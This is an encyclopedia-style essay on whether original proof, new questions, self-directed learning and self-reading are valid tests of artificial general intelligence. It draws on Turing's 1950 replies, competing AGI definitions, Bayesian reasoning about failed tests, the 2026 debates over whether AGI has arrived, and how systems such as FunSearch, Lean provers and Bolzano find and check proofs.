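# Original proof, new questions, self-directed learning and self-reading as tests of artificial general intelligence

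## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do the range of intellectual work that humans can. Researchers disagree about how broad and how capable a system must be to qualify. In 2024 Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reported that there was little agreement on what the term means and that some prominent computer scientists thought existing systems already qualified. Much of the argument is therefore about particular abilities that people have and machines are said to lack. Four that come up often are proving new mathematics, asking insightful new questions, directing one's own learning, and reading one's own source code.

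These tests are appealing partly because ordinary exams provide poor evidence of general intelligence. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that tests such as the bar exam cannot distinguish a system that regurgitates its training data from one that learns flexibly. Asking a system to prove an unproved theorem or pose a good new question avoids that problem, because there is no existing proof or question for it to regurgitate.

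According to the strongest form of the claim, today's systems learned from what people wrote and produce recombinations of it. People choose what the systems study, set the exercises and mark the results, and the systems stop learning when training stops. They also cannot inspect the machinery that produces their answers, so they cannot find and fix faults in it. However good their answers get, they therefore depend on people for their questions, education and repair. The claim is that they lack something general intelligence needs, and that more training of the same kind will not supply it.

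The premise about proof no longer holds. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that on 21 November 2026 the communities behind the proof-checking language Lean certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician had found with an AI model. The other premises need separate treatment and depend on how the systems work.

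### Models, weights and agents

Most of the claim concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A model usually has billions of weights, which determine how it behaves.

Training sets the weights. In the first stage, a program feeds the model passages from a huge collection of text and compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. This stage supports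 the charge of recombination because it rewards only a match with existing text, most of it by human authors.

In reinforcement learning, which is used in later stages of training, the model produces whole answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the behaviour behind the good scores more likely. The grader may be a person, another AI system, or a plain computer program that runs the model's code against a set of tests. If any answer that works is rewarded, a successful answer need not resemble anything in the original text. Human writing is therefore only part of what these models learn from, and it takes evidence from their output to show whether they can produce something original or only recombine what they were trained on.

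A company normally leaves a model's weights unchanged after release, and conversations with users do not alter them. A conversation does change the contents of the context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one time, including instructions, documents and the exchange so far. If a user explains a new notation on Monday, the model may apply it correctly for the rest of that conversation. In a new conversation on Tuesday, the model will not have the explanation unless other software saved it and puts it back into the window. Critics who say that models do not learn from experience usually mean that the weights do not change, while defenders tend to point to the context window and the saved notes.

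The software that saves such notes is part of a harness, the ordinary code around a model that gives it tools, memory files and repeated turns. Typically, the model produces text that requests an action, such as running a program, and the harness carries out the action, adds the result to the context window and calls the model again. A model that takes many steps towards a goal through this loop is an agent. Small error rates compound over many steps, so a task that needs twenty correct steps, each with a 97 per cent chance of going right, succeeds only about half the time.

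The phrase "its own source code" is therefore ambiguous. The harness is readable software, and an agent with access to the right files can open it. The training code is also readable, but it is stored on the developer's machines. The weights are a long list of numbers, and no line in the file explains why the model gave one answer and not another. A critic who says that AI cannot read its own source code may mean any of these, and the evidence differs for each.

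### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He then answered nine objections, and the modern claim comes mostly from two of them.

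Turing took one objection from Ada Lovelace. She wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Turing first replied that this described the evidence she had and set no limit on what machines could do. He also argued that the Engine was a universal computer, able with enough storage and speed to mimic any machine that moves between distinct states. So if any such machine can originate things, a suitably programmed Engine could have done so too.

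Turing also answered two looser forms of the objection. The first is that a machine can never do anything "really new". He replied that nobody can be sure their own original work did not grow from a seed that teaching had planted, or from well-known general principles. The second is that machines never take us by surprise. He replied that they often surprised him, and he thought critics overlook this because they assume that a mind which takes in a fact takes in all its consequences at the same moment. If that were so, working out consequences would have no value. This applies directly to mathematics, where a theorem is a consequence of axioms that everyone already has.

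Turing's reply about surprise has drawn heavy criticism. In 2001, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Bringsjord and colleagues called it "mysterious" at best. They granted that computers do things their programmers did not intend, but attributed this to carelessness, limited foresight or hardware faults, and argued that none of these amounts to the computer originating something. The entry counters that people originate something nearly every time they talk, because they produce new sentences that suit the occasion, so conversation is a fair test of origination. This seems right as far as it goes, but language models now meet that standard every day. Anyone who still wants to press Lovelace's objection has to ask for more than new and fitting sentences, and new theorems and new questions are the obvious candidates.

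The other ancestor is a group of arguments that Turing called "arguments from various disabilities". He observed that people grant that machines can do a good deal, then insist that no machine will ever do X. His examples of X include falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream, as well as the abilities to "have initiative", "learn from experience", "be the subject of its own thought" and "do something really new". Those four abilities cover most of the present-day list.

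Turing noted that people rarely offer any support for such statements, and he guessed that they generalize from the machines they have seen. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, all of them ugly, inflexible and built for one narrow purpose, and concludes that machines must be like that. He compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. He thought many of the limits came from the tiny storage of the machines people had seen. This explanation is a good one for 1950, but it works less well against a critic who has used current systems at length and reports a specific failure, because that critic is no longer generalizing from older, simpler machines.

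Turing was more concrete about self-reference. If a machine is solving the equation *x*² − 40*x* − 11 = 0, that equation is naturally called its subject matter, and a machine can be its own subject matter in the same sense: it can help to write its own programs, predict the effect of changes to its own structure, and revise its programs after observing the results of its own behaviour. He expected all this in "the near future". The reply covers a machine that works on itself as it might work on any other object. It leaves open whether a machine could report accurately on what is going on inside it at a given moment, which is what some people who raise the objection want. Turing was aware that they might not be satisfied. He wrote that if someone describes how a machine could do one of these things, people will find the method "rather base", since it has to be mechanical.

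Turing gives his answer on learning in the last part of the paper. He suggested writing a simple program that imitates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one that imitates an adult's. Rewards would make the behaviour that preceded them more likely, and punishments would make it less likely, which is close to what engineers now call reinforcement learning. But a reward or punishment carries very little information. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before finding it. Turing therefore thought the teacher also needed a language for giving instructions. He had tried some of this on a machine of his own and taught it "a few things", but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

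Turing expected some readers to find a learning machine paradoxical, because a machine's rules are supposed to describe how it will behave whatever happens to it. He answered that the rules that change in learning are lesser ones that hold only temporarily. This is true of a present-day model, whose weights change during training while the training procedure stays fixed. Turing also foresaw that the teacher would often know little about what was going on inside the machine, and he thought this made it odd to say that a machine does only what we know how to order it to do.

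This answer leaves a gap, though, because the teacher is still a person who picks the lessons and judges the results. Turing allowed that a machine might work out for itself some of the rules that guide its reasoning, but he gave no separate reply on initiative. The closest he came was a comparison between minds and atomic piles. He suggested that an idea put into most minds produces less than one idea in return, just as a neutron entering a small pile sets off a disturbance that dies away. A few minds are "supercritical", and a single idea sets off a whole theory in them. He left open whether a machine could be made supercritical, and he did not claim that the analogy proved anything.

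Turing also answered an objection based on the limits of proof. Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 that any sufficiently powerful logical system, if consistent, contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Turing had shown, in a related result, that for any given machine there are questions it will answer wrongly or never answer. Some took this to mean that machines have a limit that the human intellect does not. Turing replied that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such a limit, and that a person who outdoes one machine on such a question has not outdone every machine.

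### Recent versions of the claim

Turing's opponents mostly argued that machines would never have these abilities. People who make similar arguments today tend to say that machines don't have them yet, and some of these people expect AGI soon. In *At the threshold*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre included a table of fifteen abilities in which AI fell short of human experts. For each, he estimated how likely developers were to reach human level by scaling up current techniques, by adding known techniques, or only by inventing new ones. Five of the abilities concern self-direction, originality and self-knowledge.

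| Ability | Scaling current techniques | Adding known techniques | Inventing new techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Self-direction | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| Learning and memory | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| Self-reference (reasoning about oneself in one's situation) | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| Self-awareness (knowledge of one's own thoughts) | 20% | 55% | 25% |

The entry on originality carefully states the recombination charge. Aguirre wrote that models are creative in transforming and combining existing work, whereas people can build new frameworks, and he conceded that the two can be hard to tell apart. On learning, he noted that techniques existed for continual learning, in which a system keeps learning without losing what it learned before, but that developers had not yet built them into large models. He concluded from the table that AI was on track to exceed human intelligence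 broadly without any fundamentally new idea. The percentages are one informed person's guesses, and apart from the row on reasoning, the table describes systems of mid-2024, so it is better evidence of what people thought was missing then than of what is missing now.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, emphasizes the ability to pose new questions. In an interview with Big Technology, he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, including the highest creativity of scientists and artists, and said that "coming up with a breakthrough conjecture" is much harder than solving one. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* reports his example of the board game Go, which a machine can play at world-champion level, and his question of whether a machine could have invented it. The same page reports that he expects AGI in perhaps three to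 five years, so he evidently thinks developers can close this gap.

The argument continued after the Riemann proof but shifted towards whether AI can ask good questions. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) recounts that less than a week after the news, a fellow researcher told him that AI is incapable of genuine creativity, and that this is why no AI has ever come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström called this moving the goalposts. The accusation is fair against anyone who used to offer hard proofs as the test and has now switched to questions. It does not fit Hassabis, who described inventing conjectures as a benchmark he had "always" had. Researchers can investigate whether AI can ask good questions, whatever the motive for raising the issue.

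Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, focused on learning instead. Two days after the proof was announced, when Elon Musk had declared that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun answered that there were still no cars able to drive themselves everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours and the companies have billions of hours of training data. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also printed some of the replies, including that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training and that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. The first reply has some force, since a learner driver already knows how objects move and what pedestrians tend to do. But LeCun's complaint is about how much practice a system needs, not whether it can choose what to practise, and a system could learn quickly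 while studying only what people gave it.

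## When a missing ability shows that a system is not general

A system that lacks one of the four abilities may still be general, depending on how that ability relates to general intelligence. People arguing about these gaps tend to confuse three such relations.

If an ability is necessary, meaning that every general system has it, one clear failure shows that a system is not general, but a success doesn't show that it is. If an ability is sufficient, meaning that only general systems have it, one success shows that a system is general, but a failure shows nothing. If general systems merely have the ability more often than other systems do, success and failure both change the probability that a system is general, and somebody has to estimate by how much.

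Original proof shows how people come to confuse a sufficient test of general intelligence with a necessary one. It looked like a good test because a machine that passed would have done something new and very hard, and it would be awkward to keep denying that the machine was intelligent. That is a reason to think original proof is sufficient. But while no machine could pass, critics cited the failure as though proof were necessary, which the test's difficulty does not support. If anything, a larger number of general systems will fail a harder test.

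Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they treat a high exam score as enough to show that a system is general. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus wrote that a generally intelligent system would presumably do well on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), but that strong results, even across many tasks, are not sufficient evidence of general intelligence.

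### The four abilities in people

People are the standard example of general intelligence, so an ability that ordinary people lack cannot be necessary for being as general as a person. This check divides the four abilities fairly clearly into those that may be necessary and those that are not.

Very few people ever prove a new theorem. Surgeons, novelists and most engineers never do, and nobody doubts their general intelligence. Many of them could arguably have learned to, but counting that changes the test to one of learning ability. In the discussion under *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter endorsed Steven Byrnes's view that the mark of AGI is the ability to work out how to do unfamiliar things, rather than the number of things a system can already do. Another proposed the standard of a median person with one month of training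 in the task. The median person could not prove a new theorem after a month of training, so this standard tests how well a system learns, and a proof is at most one sign of that.

Whether an inability to ask new questions shows that a system is not general depends on how good the questions have to be. Small children often ask new questions, some of them good, but hardly anyone poses one that occupies a field for a century and a half. The colleague who told Häggström that no AI has come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis was setting a standard that nearly all professional mathematicians also fail to meet.

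Learning is different because nearly everyone does it on their own. A child who keeps climbing the same stairs has picked a task, practised it and noticed when it went right. Adults do much the same with a new phone or a new city. Schools and instructors add a great deal, but a person who could learn nothing unless someone else set the exercises and marked the answers would be severely disabled. Of the four abilities, only self-directed learning can seriously be argued to be necessary for general intelligence. Even that argument is open to doubt, since a person whose brain injury prevents new lasting memories can still reason and talk about almost anything.

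People cannot list the strengths of the connections between their nerve cells, and they were generally intelligent long before anyone knew that nerve cells existed. A system's inability to read its own source code therefore does not show that it is not general. People do have a patchy ability to monitor their own thinking, such as noticing that they are guessing or have forgotten a name. A critic has a better case if they mean that a system lacks this ability, but self-monitoring does not require access to source code.

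All of this compares a system with one ordinary person. The LessWrong post complains that many definitions instead implicitly require a system to do whatever any human can do, including Einstein, and that people then cite a model's failure to meet that standard as a failure to reach human level. One reader reversed the post's title, replying that a definition which includes most humans is the bad one, because everything interesting that humanity does depends on abilities that most humans lack.

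The reply is reasonable for someone mainly interested in what AI will do to the world, since most writers on the dangers of AI did not have in mind a machine equal to an average office worker. But falling short of the best mathematicians shows only that a system does not match humanity as a whole. It could still be as general as a person. Breakthrough conjectures are necessary under Hassabis's definition, which includes the highest creativity of scientists and artists and so compares a system with all of humanity, but not under a definition based on a typical adult.

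### What the definitions require

Published definitions of AGI and of intelligence differ in what they measure. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In a widely cited 2007 definition, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments (summarized in Quattrociocchi and colleagues). François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, rejects performance as the unit of measurement. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that are new to it (Aguilera Briones, 2026, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*).

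Google DeepMind's 2023 "Levels of AGI" framework grades performance and breadth separately. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) describes its performance scale as running from "Emerging", about the level of an unskilled human, to "Superhuman", which means outperforming all humans. A later DeepMind proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), splits cognition into ten faculties and compares each system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's, and scores systems on ten abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence.

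None of these definitions was written with the four abilities in mind, so the entries below involve some interpretation.

| Definition | Original proof | New questions | Self-directed learning | Reading one's own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Only for the few jobs that involve it | Only as far as the work needs them | Implied, since most jobs require some | No |
| Legg and Hutter | Only where a proof is the goal | No | Learning implied by unfamiliar environments; choosing what to learn is not | No |
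| Chollet | No | No | Learning is the whole measure, but the tester supplies the tasks | No |
| "Levels of AGI" | Only at the highest levels | Only at the highest levels | Learning new skills counts towards breadth | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | No, apart from credit for producing ideas quickly | Storing new information counts for 10%; choosing it does not count | No |
| Burnell and colleagues | No | Not scored separately | Learning is one of the ten faculties | No, but self-monitoring is one of the ten |

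The right-hand column is almost empty. In the older literature, the 2007 book that gave AGI its name comes closest to requiring self-knowledge. According to Burnell and colleagues, it described systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that could learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were created. Hendrycks and colleagues list a separate category, "Recursive AI", for a system that can carry out all of AI research and development by itself. They say such systems could arrive before or after AGI. A machine that understands and improves its own code would be well on the way to that category but could still fall short of AGI as they define it.

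Every row includes learning in some form, but hardly any include choosing what to learn, which critics emphasize. Only definitions based on how a mind works inside require that choice. Subasioglu and Subasioglu contrast these with definitions based on performance, and argue that a truly intelligent system needs an inner drive to seek out new experiences. Burnell and colleagues instead measure what a system accomplishes, whatever the mechanism. They also test the whole system, including its tools, so an agent that learned by keeping good notes in a file could score well on learning even though its weights never changed.

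Burnell and colleagues sensibly choose not to score creativity. People usually call an output creative if it is both new and good, but judgments of what is good are subjective and depend on the field, and both qualities are arguably just features of intelligent behaviour. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test ingredients of creativity, such as the ability to produce many distinct ideas. This makes the test fairer, but a system could do well on the ingredients and never ask a question worth pursuing.

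The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues scores a system on ten abilities, each worth 10%, and a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. Mathematics is worth ten points, two each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, and GPT-5 earned all ten. A system that proved the Riemann hypothesis would therefore get the same mathematics score as GPT-5. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new information in long-term memory.

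The scoring treats such a zero oddly, because adding up the points makes the abilities interchangeable. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) points out that a system with 90% on processing speed and nothing on memory storage earns nine points towards AGI, and he asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions could count as generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a total can hide this kind of failure and recommend publishing the whole profile. The top of the scale has the opposite problem. Only 100% counts as AGI, so every item is necessary, including one point for handling a mouse, which a system might show by drawing as many circles as possible in 20 seconds. Slowness with a mouse would rule out AGI as firmly as an inability to learn, which doesn't seem right either.

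Some of the test items are also weak. One example, meant to check whether a system can follow a long video, asks who took credit for a particular feat in the film *Wicked*. A language model that had read a plot summary could answer without watching anything. The sources for the calculus questions include the College Board's published sample questions, which may well be in a model's training data. The paper partly anticipates these problems. It advises evaluators to rephrase questions, and it says that solving its examples does not show that a system has solved the task. The post *a bad definition of agi* complains more broadly that the paper promised a definition but offers a test. That is a little unfair, since the sentence about the well-educated adult is a definition, but the paper relies entirely on the test to judge whether a system meets it.

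Any human test is harder to interpret when a machine takes it. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so a good vocabulary score is some evidence that a person reasons well. A model trained on most of the internet will have an enormous vocabulary even if it reasons badly, so the same score is weaker evidence about its reasoning.

Aguilera Briones examined how the choice of definition affects the verdict on whether a system is AGI. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he assessed the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks under five families of definition. The claim was supported under the performance-based family but not under three others, and it could not be judged under the economic family without data on how far AI was replacing labour. He did all the scoring himself, so the exercise is more an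 illustration than a finding, and newer systems might get different verdicts. It does explain how two well-informed people can reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

### How much a failure should count

If an ability is only correlated with generality, its weight as evidence is a matter of probability. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a system is general after it fails a test:

odds after failing = odds before × P(fail | general) / P(fail | not general)

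Here P(fail | general) is the probability that a general system would fail the test, and P(fail | not general) is the same probability for a system that isn't general. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the failure is not evidence either way. The further it falls below 1, the more the failure counts against generality. If an ability is strictly necessary for generality, no general system fails the test, so the ratio is 0 and a single failure shows that the system is not general.

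The probabilities in this table are invented to show how the arithmetic works. They start from a 50% chance that the system is general.

| Test (invented numbers) | P(fail \| general) | P(fail \| not general) | Ratio for failing | Chance of being general after failing | Chance after passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining its own weights | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 49.7% | 60% |
| Proving an important new theorem | 0.90 | 0.995 | 0.90 | 47.5% | 95% |
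| Learning from experience | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 5.9% | 83% |

Failing to read its own weights lowers the probability that a system is general from 50% to only 49.7%, because nearly all the general systems we know of, namely humans, would fail too. Failing to learn from experience lowers it from 50% to below 6%. Failing to prove theorems barely lowers the probability, while succeeding raises it a lot, as one would expect of a test that is close to sufficient for generality but far from necessary.

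Nobody has a sample of general machines from which to measure these probabilities, so the left-hand figures have to come mainly from people, and a machine might be general in a very different way. It is also easy to count the same failure twice. If a model cannot keep what it learns, it will probably also do badly on projects that last for weeks, and multiplying the two ratios as though they were independent would exaggerate the evidence. The calculation is still useful for locating the disagreement. Someone who thinks AI's inability to read its own source code is strong evidence against generality has to argue that almost any general system could do so, which is difficult because humans are general and cannot do the equivalent.

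### What passing shows, and when critics may move the bar

The figure of 95% for a system that proves an important theorem depends on how rarely a system that isn't general would prove one. Suppose engineers build programs that only search for proofs, and these succeed 10% of the time. P(pass | not general) for such programs is then 0.10, the same as the invented figure for general systems, so a success is no evidence that a system is general. The other tests have the same weakness. If reading one's own code only means opening the file, a script of a few lines can do it. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) gives the pocket calculator as an example of a machine that is superhuman but narrow. Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the example of pigeons that experimenters trained to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then do the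 same with pictures they had never seen, but nobody took them to be capable of abstract thought.

So it matters what else the same system can do. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) stresses that it must be the same system when discussing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of its president Greg Brockman describing Astra's release as the beginning of "the AGI era". But according to OpenAI, a more capable internal model generated the proof, and Astra helped to formalize and verify it. The combined best achievements of several systems don't show what any one of them can do. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage's proposed test guards against a lucky narrow success by setting ten substantially different tasks and treating eight passes as strong evidence of generality.

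Critics can have a good reason to drop a test that a machine has just passed, though they are usually accused of moving the goalposts. Sometimes the accusation is justified. In the *Nature* commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) wrote that hypotheses which retreat before each new success are a dogmatic commitment to scepticism and not a scientific theory. But consider chess, which many people once thought required general intelligence to play excellently. Then programs that could do nothing else won by searching enormous numbers of positions. Those people had learned that P(pass | not general) was much higher than they had assumed, so they were right to stop using the test.

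Critics who revise a test after a system passes it should give evidence about that system, such as failures on easier tasks that a general system could do. The pass alone doesn't show that the test was bad. It also helps if critics write down in advance what would change their minds, as Marcus and Brundage did.

Enthusiasts also change the standard for AGI. Musser recounts that the field used to redraw the line between humans and machines after every advance to keep them apart, and says that the leading laboratories are now trying to erase it. Earlier in 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had already arrived. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, his working definition was an agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. He said again in September, after the release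 of Astra, that AGI had arrived. AGI Society noted that neither he nor Brockman specified a definition or a test.

### Whether AGI is already here

The dispute continued through 2026, and much of it was about whether a system that does not learn on the job can count as general. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that January, Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risk of AI taking over the world, rejected a claim that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI or at least met OpenAI's definition. As an everyday example, she said it could not run a profitable vending machine. She thought AI agents had lower success rates on long, open-ended projects, even as they surpassed experts on one-shot tasks, because they still lagged behind people in some core abilities, including learning on the job and flexible long-term memory. She did not expect better prompts or software around the model to be enough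 to fix this.

Chen and colleagues took the other side in February. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" we already have artificial systems that are generally intelligent. They looked for increasingly demanding evidence, as we do with people. Johnson, writing for UC San Diego, describes three tiers of this evidence: basic literacy and adequate conversation; olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields; and revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues argued that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and that the third cannot be a requirement because few humans reach it. They granted that models do not form their own goals, but argued that intelligence does not require autonomy.

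This treats original discovery as the comparison with people suggests. The commentary's reply about autonomy is less satisfying. I think most readers would grant that a person who never started anything unprompted could still be intelligent, but never doing so would also limit what that person learned. Another problem, raised in the blog post *Turing cycles* (2026), is that the commentary shifts from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as though the two were the same. For researchers and investors, AGI has usually meant something more specific than being fairly intelligent about many things.

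*AGI is Here*, a LessWrong post from later in February, makes a more modest case. Its author drew four criteria from what he would have expected of AGI in 2018: it can think and reason in new ways, make new plans, achieve goals (including intermediate goals it sets itself), and make a meaningful attempt at most tasks a human can do. He thought Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 clearly met the first three. On the fourth, he conceded that they could not make a peanut butter sandwich, but attributed this more to the harness than to the model. He called the result "minimum viable AGI" and acknowledged that it had not solved continual learning.

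Readers objected that he gave no examples to support the first three criteria, and he admitted that he was not trying to argue rigorously. One user, whose models kept failing to follow numbered instructions, suggested that he had mistaken a model steered by a patient expert for an AGI. Another thought that agents that update their own notes and skills might already have a weak form of continual learning. The objection about steering is the most damaging, because the expert may be supplying the direction and judgement that critics say the model lacks.

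The two sides agreed on more than their headlines suggest. Cotra said that we had certainly built things that are "pretty general and pretty intelligent", and *AGI is Here* accepted that the grander version of AGI had not arrived. Both accepted that the models did not learn as people do, but only Cotra treated this as a reason not to call them AGI. Further mathematical results would therefore not have settled the disagreement, though better evidence about learning might have. The disagreement continued with later models. In September, Ben Goertzel, a researcher who helped popularize the term AGI, told Musser that Astra saved him time but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it still lacked a creative spark.

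Cotra suggested that people stop arguing about the term AGI and forecast something more concrete, such as a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems with enough chips, robots and power stations to keep making copies of themselves if every human died. Most definitions of AGI don't require original discovery, but her milestone would, because these systems would have to discover new science and invent new technology to keep growing. She thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. She expected many people who say we already have AGI to find that forecast crazy.

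## How AI systems find proofs and how the proofs are checked

How strongly a new proof suggests that a system is general depends partly on how the system found it, because a narrow proof-search program might find one too. AI systems have used three main methods: evolving short programs, writing proofs in a formal language, and writing proofs in prose. In each, a model proposes many candidates and something else rejects the bad ones. The methods differ most in how reliably they reject bad candidates.

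### Evolving programs

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, paired a language model with a program that scored its suggestions. One of its targets was the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each dimension, so that no three of the points lie on a line. FunSearch asked the model for a short program that would choose the points, rather than for the points themselves. It ran the program and scored it by how many points it chose without breaking the rule. It then put some of the best programs back into the model's prompt, asked for a better one, and repeated this many times. Most suggestions were useless, but they did little harm because the scorer discarded them.

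FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. Any two points in this grid determine the third point on their line, so a computer can easily check the result by confirming that, for each of the 130,816 pairs of points in the set, the third point is outside it.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, applied the same idea to longer programs. The method works well when the answer is an object that a computer can score. For example, finding a cap set of 512 points proves that sets of that size exist. Running the search for longer won't rule out a set of 513 points, because that takes an argument covering every possible set.

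### Formal provers and Lean

A computer can check such an argument if someone writes it in a language with exact rules. The most widely used is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. Here is a Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
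    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines are the statement that if two natural numbers, *a* and *b*, are each twice some number, then *a* + *b* is also twice some number. The proof starts after the word `by`. Its first two lines name the halves *k* and *m*. The last line gives *k* + *m* as half of the sum, and `omega`, a built-in procedure for simple arithmetic, confirms that 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*). If the last line had given *k* + *m* + 1 instead, Lean would have reported an error.

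Commands such as `obtain` and `omega` are called tactics. They build a much more detailed proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that proof against the rules of logic. A mistake in `omega` therefore can't make Lean accept a false theorem as long as the kernel works. Authors usually build on Mathlib, a community library of definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked.

While someone writes a proof, Lean tracks the available assumptions and what remains to be proved. This makes proving a theorem a little like playing a board game. A model receives the current position and proposes a tactic, and Lean returns either a new position or an error. A search program can explore many lines of play at once. When one ends in a complete proof, training rewards the model for the tactics that led to it.

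Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the best-known system of this type. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang et al., 2026) recounts that AlphaProof worked on the non-geometry problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, while AlphaGeometry 2 worked on the geometry. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, the equivalent of a silver medal and one point short of gold. The result was impressive, but it was weak evidence of generality because the systems were specialized and experts had first translated the problems into formal language by hand.

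### General models and the Bolzano experiment

General reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They can write a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, so nobody has to translate the problem into a formal language first, and the proof can draw on areas of mathematics that Mathlib doesn't cover. But no kernel checks these proofs for errors, so developers often use further model calls to criticize them.

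Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026), in *Bolzano*, describe an open-source system that searches for proofs in rounds. Each round starts with the problem and three shared documents, which contain notes on ideas and dead ends, detailed candidate proofs, and an account of progress toward a solution. Several provers, each a separate call to a language model, read the same documents and work without seeing one another's answers. A verifier then reads all the answers, looks for unjustified steps, and decides what to add to the documents or replace in them. Finally, a summarizer writes a short account of the round. In the reported experiments, none of these agents could search the web or run code.

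The shared documents let a prover repair a gap that the verifier found in an earlier round, but they can also preserve mistakes. The verifier is a language model, and if it accepts a false lemma (an intermediate result), later agents may build on it and repeat it with increasing confidence.

Mathematicians first used Bolzano on eight problems that experts had selected, sometimes giving it strategic advice, and experts checked all eight proofs. Zámečník and colleagues then had it attempt about 3,800 problems without human guidance on individual problems. To find these problems, language-model agents read collections of research papers, picked out open questions, searched for existing answers, and wrote up each remaining question as a self-contained task.

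| Source of the problems | Attempted | Flagged as promising | Counted as solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| New preprints in combinatorics and algorithms | 1,600 | 250 | 90 (estimate) |
| Papers accepted to STOC 2026, a top conference in theoretical computer science | 420 | 41 | 4 (confirmed) |
| Earlier papers from STOC and two similar conferences | 900 | 57 | 40 (estimate) |
| Work connected with a combinatorics workshop | 880 | 137 | 80 (estimate) |
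| Total | 3,800 | 485 | 214 |

The total of 214 is about 5.6% of the attempts, but 210 of those are estimates based partly on language models' judgments of whether the proof was correct and answered the question. Zámečník and colleagues say feedback from many of the source papers' authors suggests the estimates are reasonable. Those authors definitely confirmed four results, all from the STOC papers, and for two of them they reviewed only the main idea, not the full proof. Four out of 420 isn't a success rate either, because the team chose which results to send out and did not systematically review anything Bolzano had not flagged.

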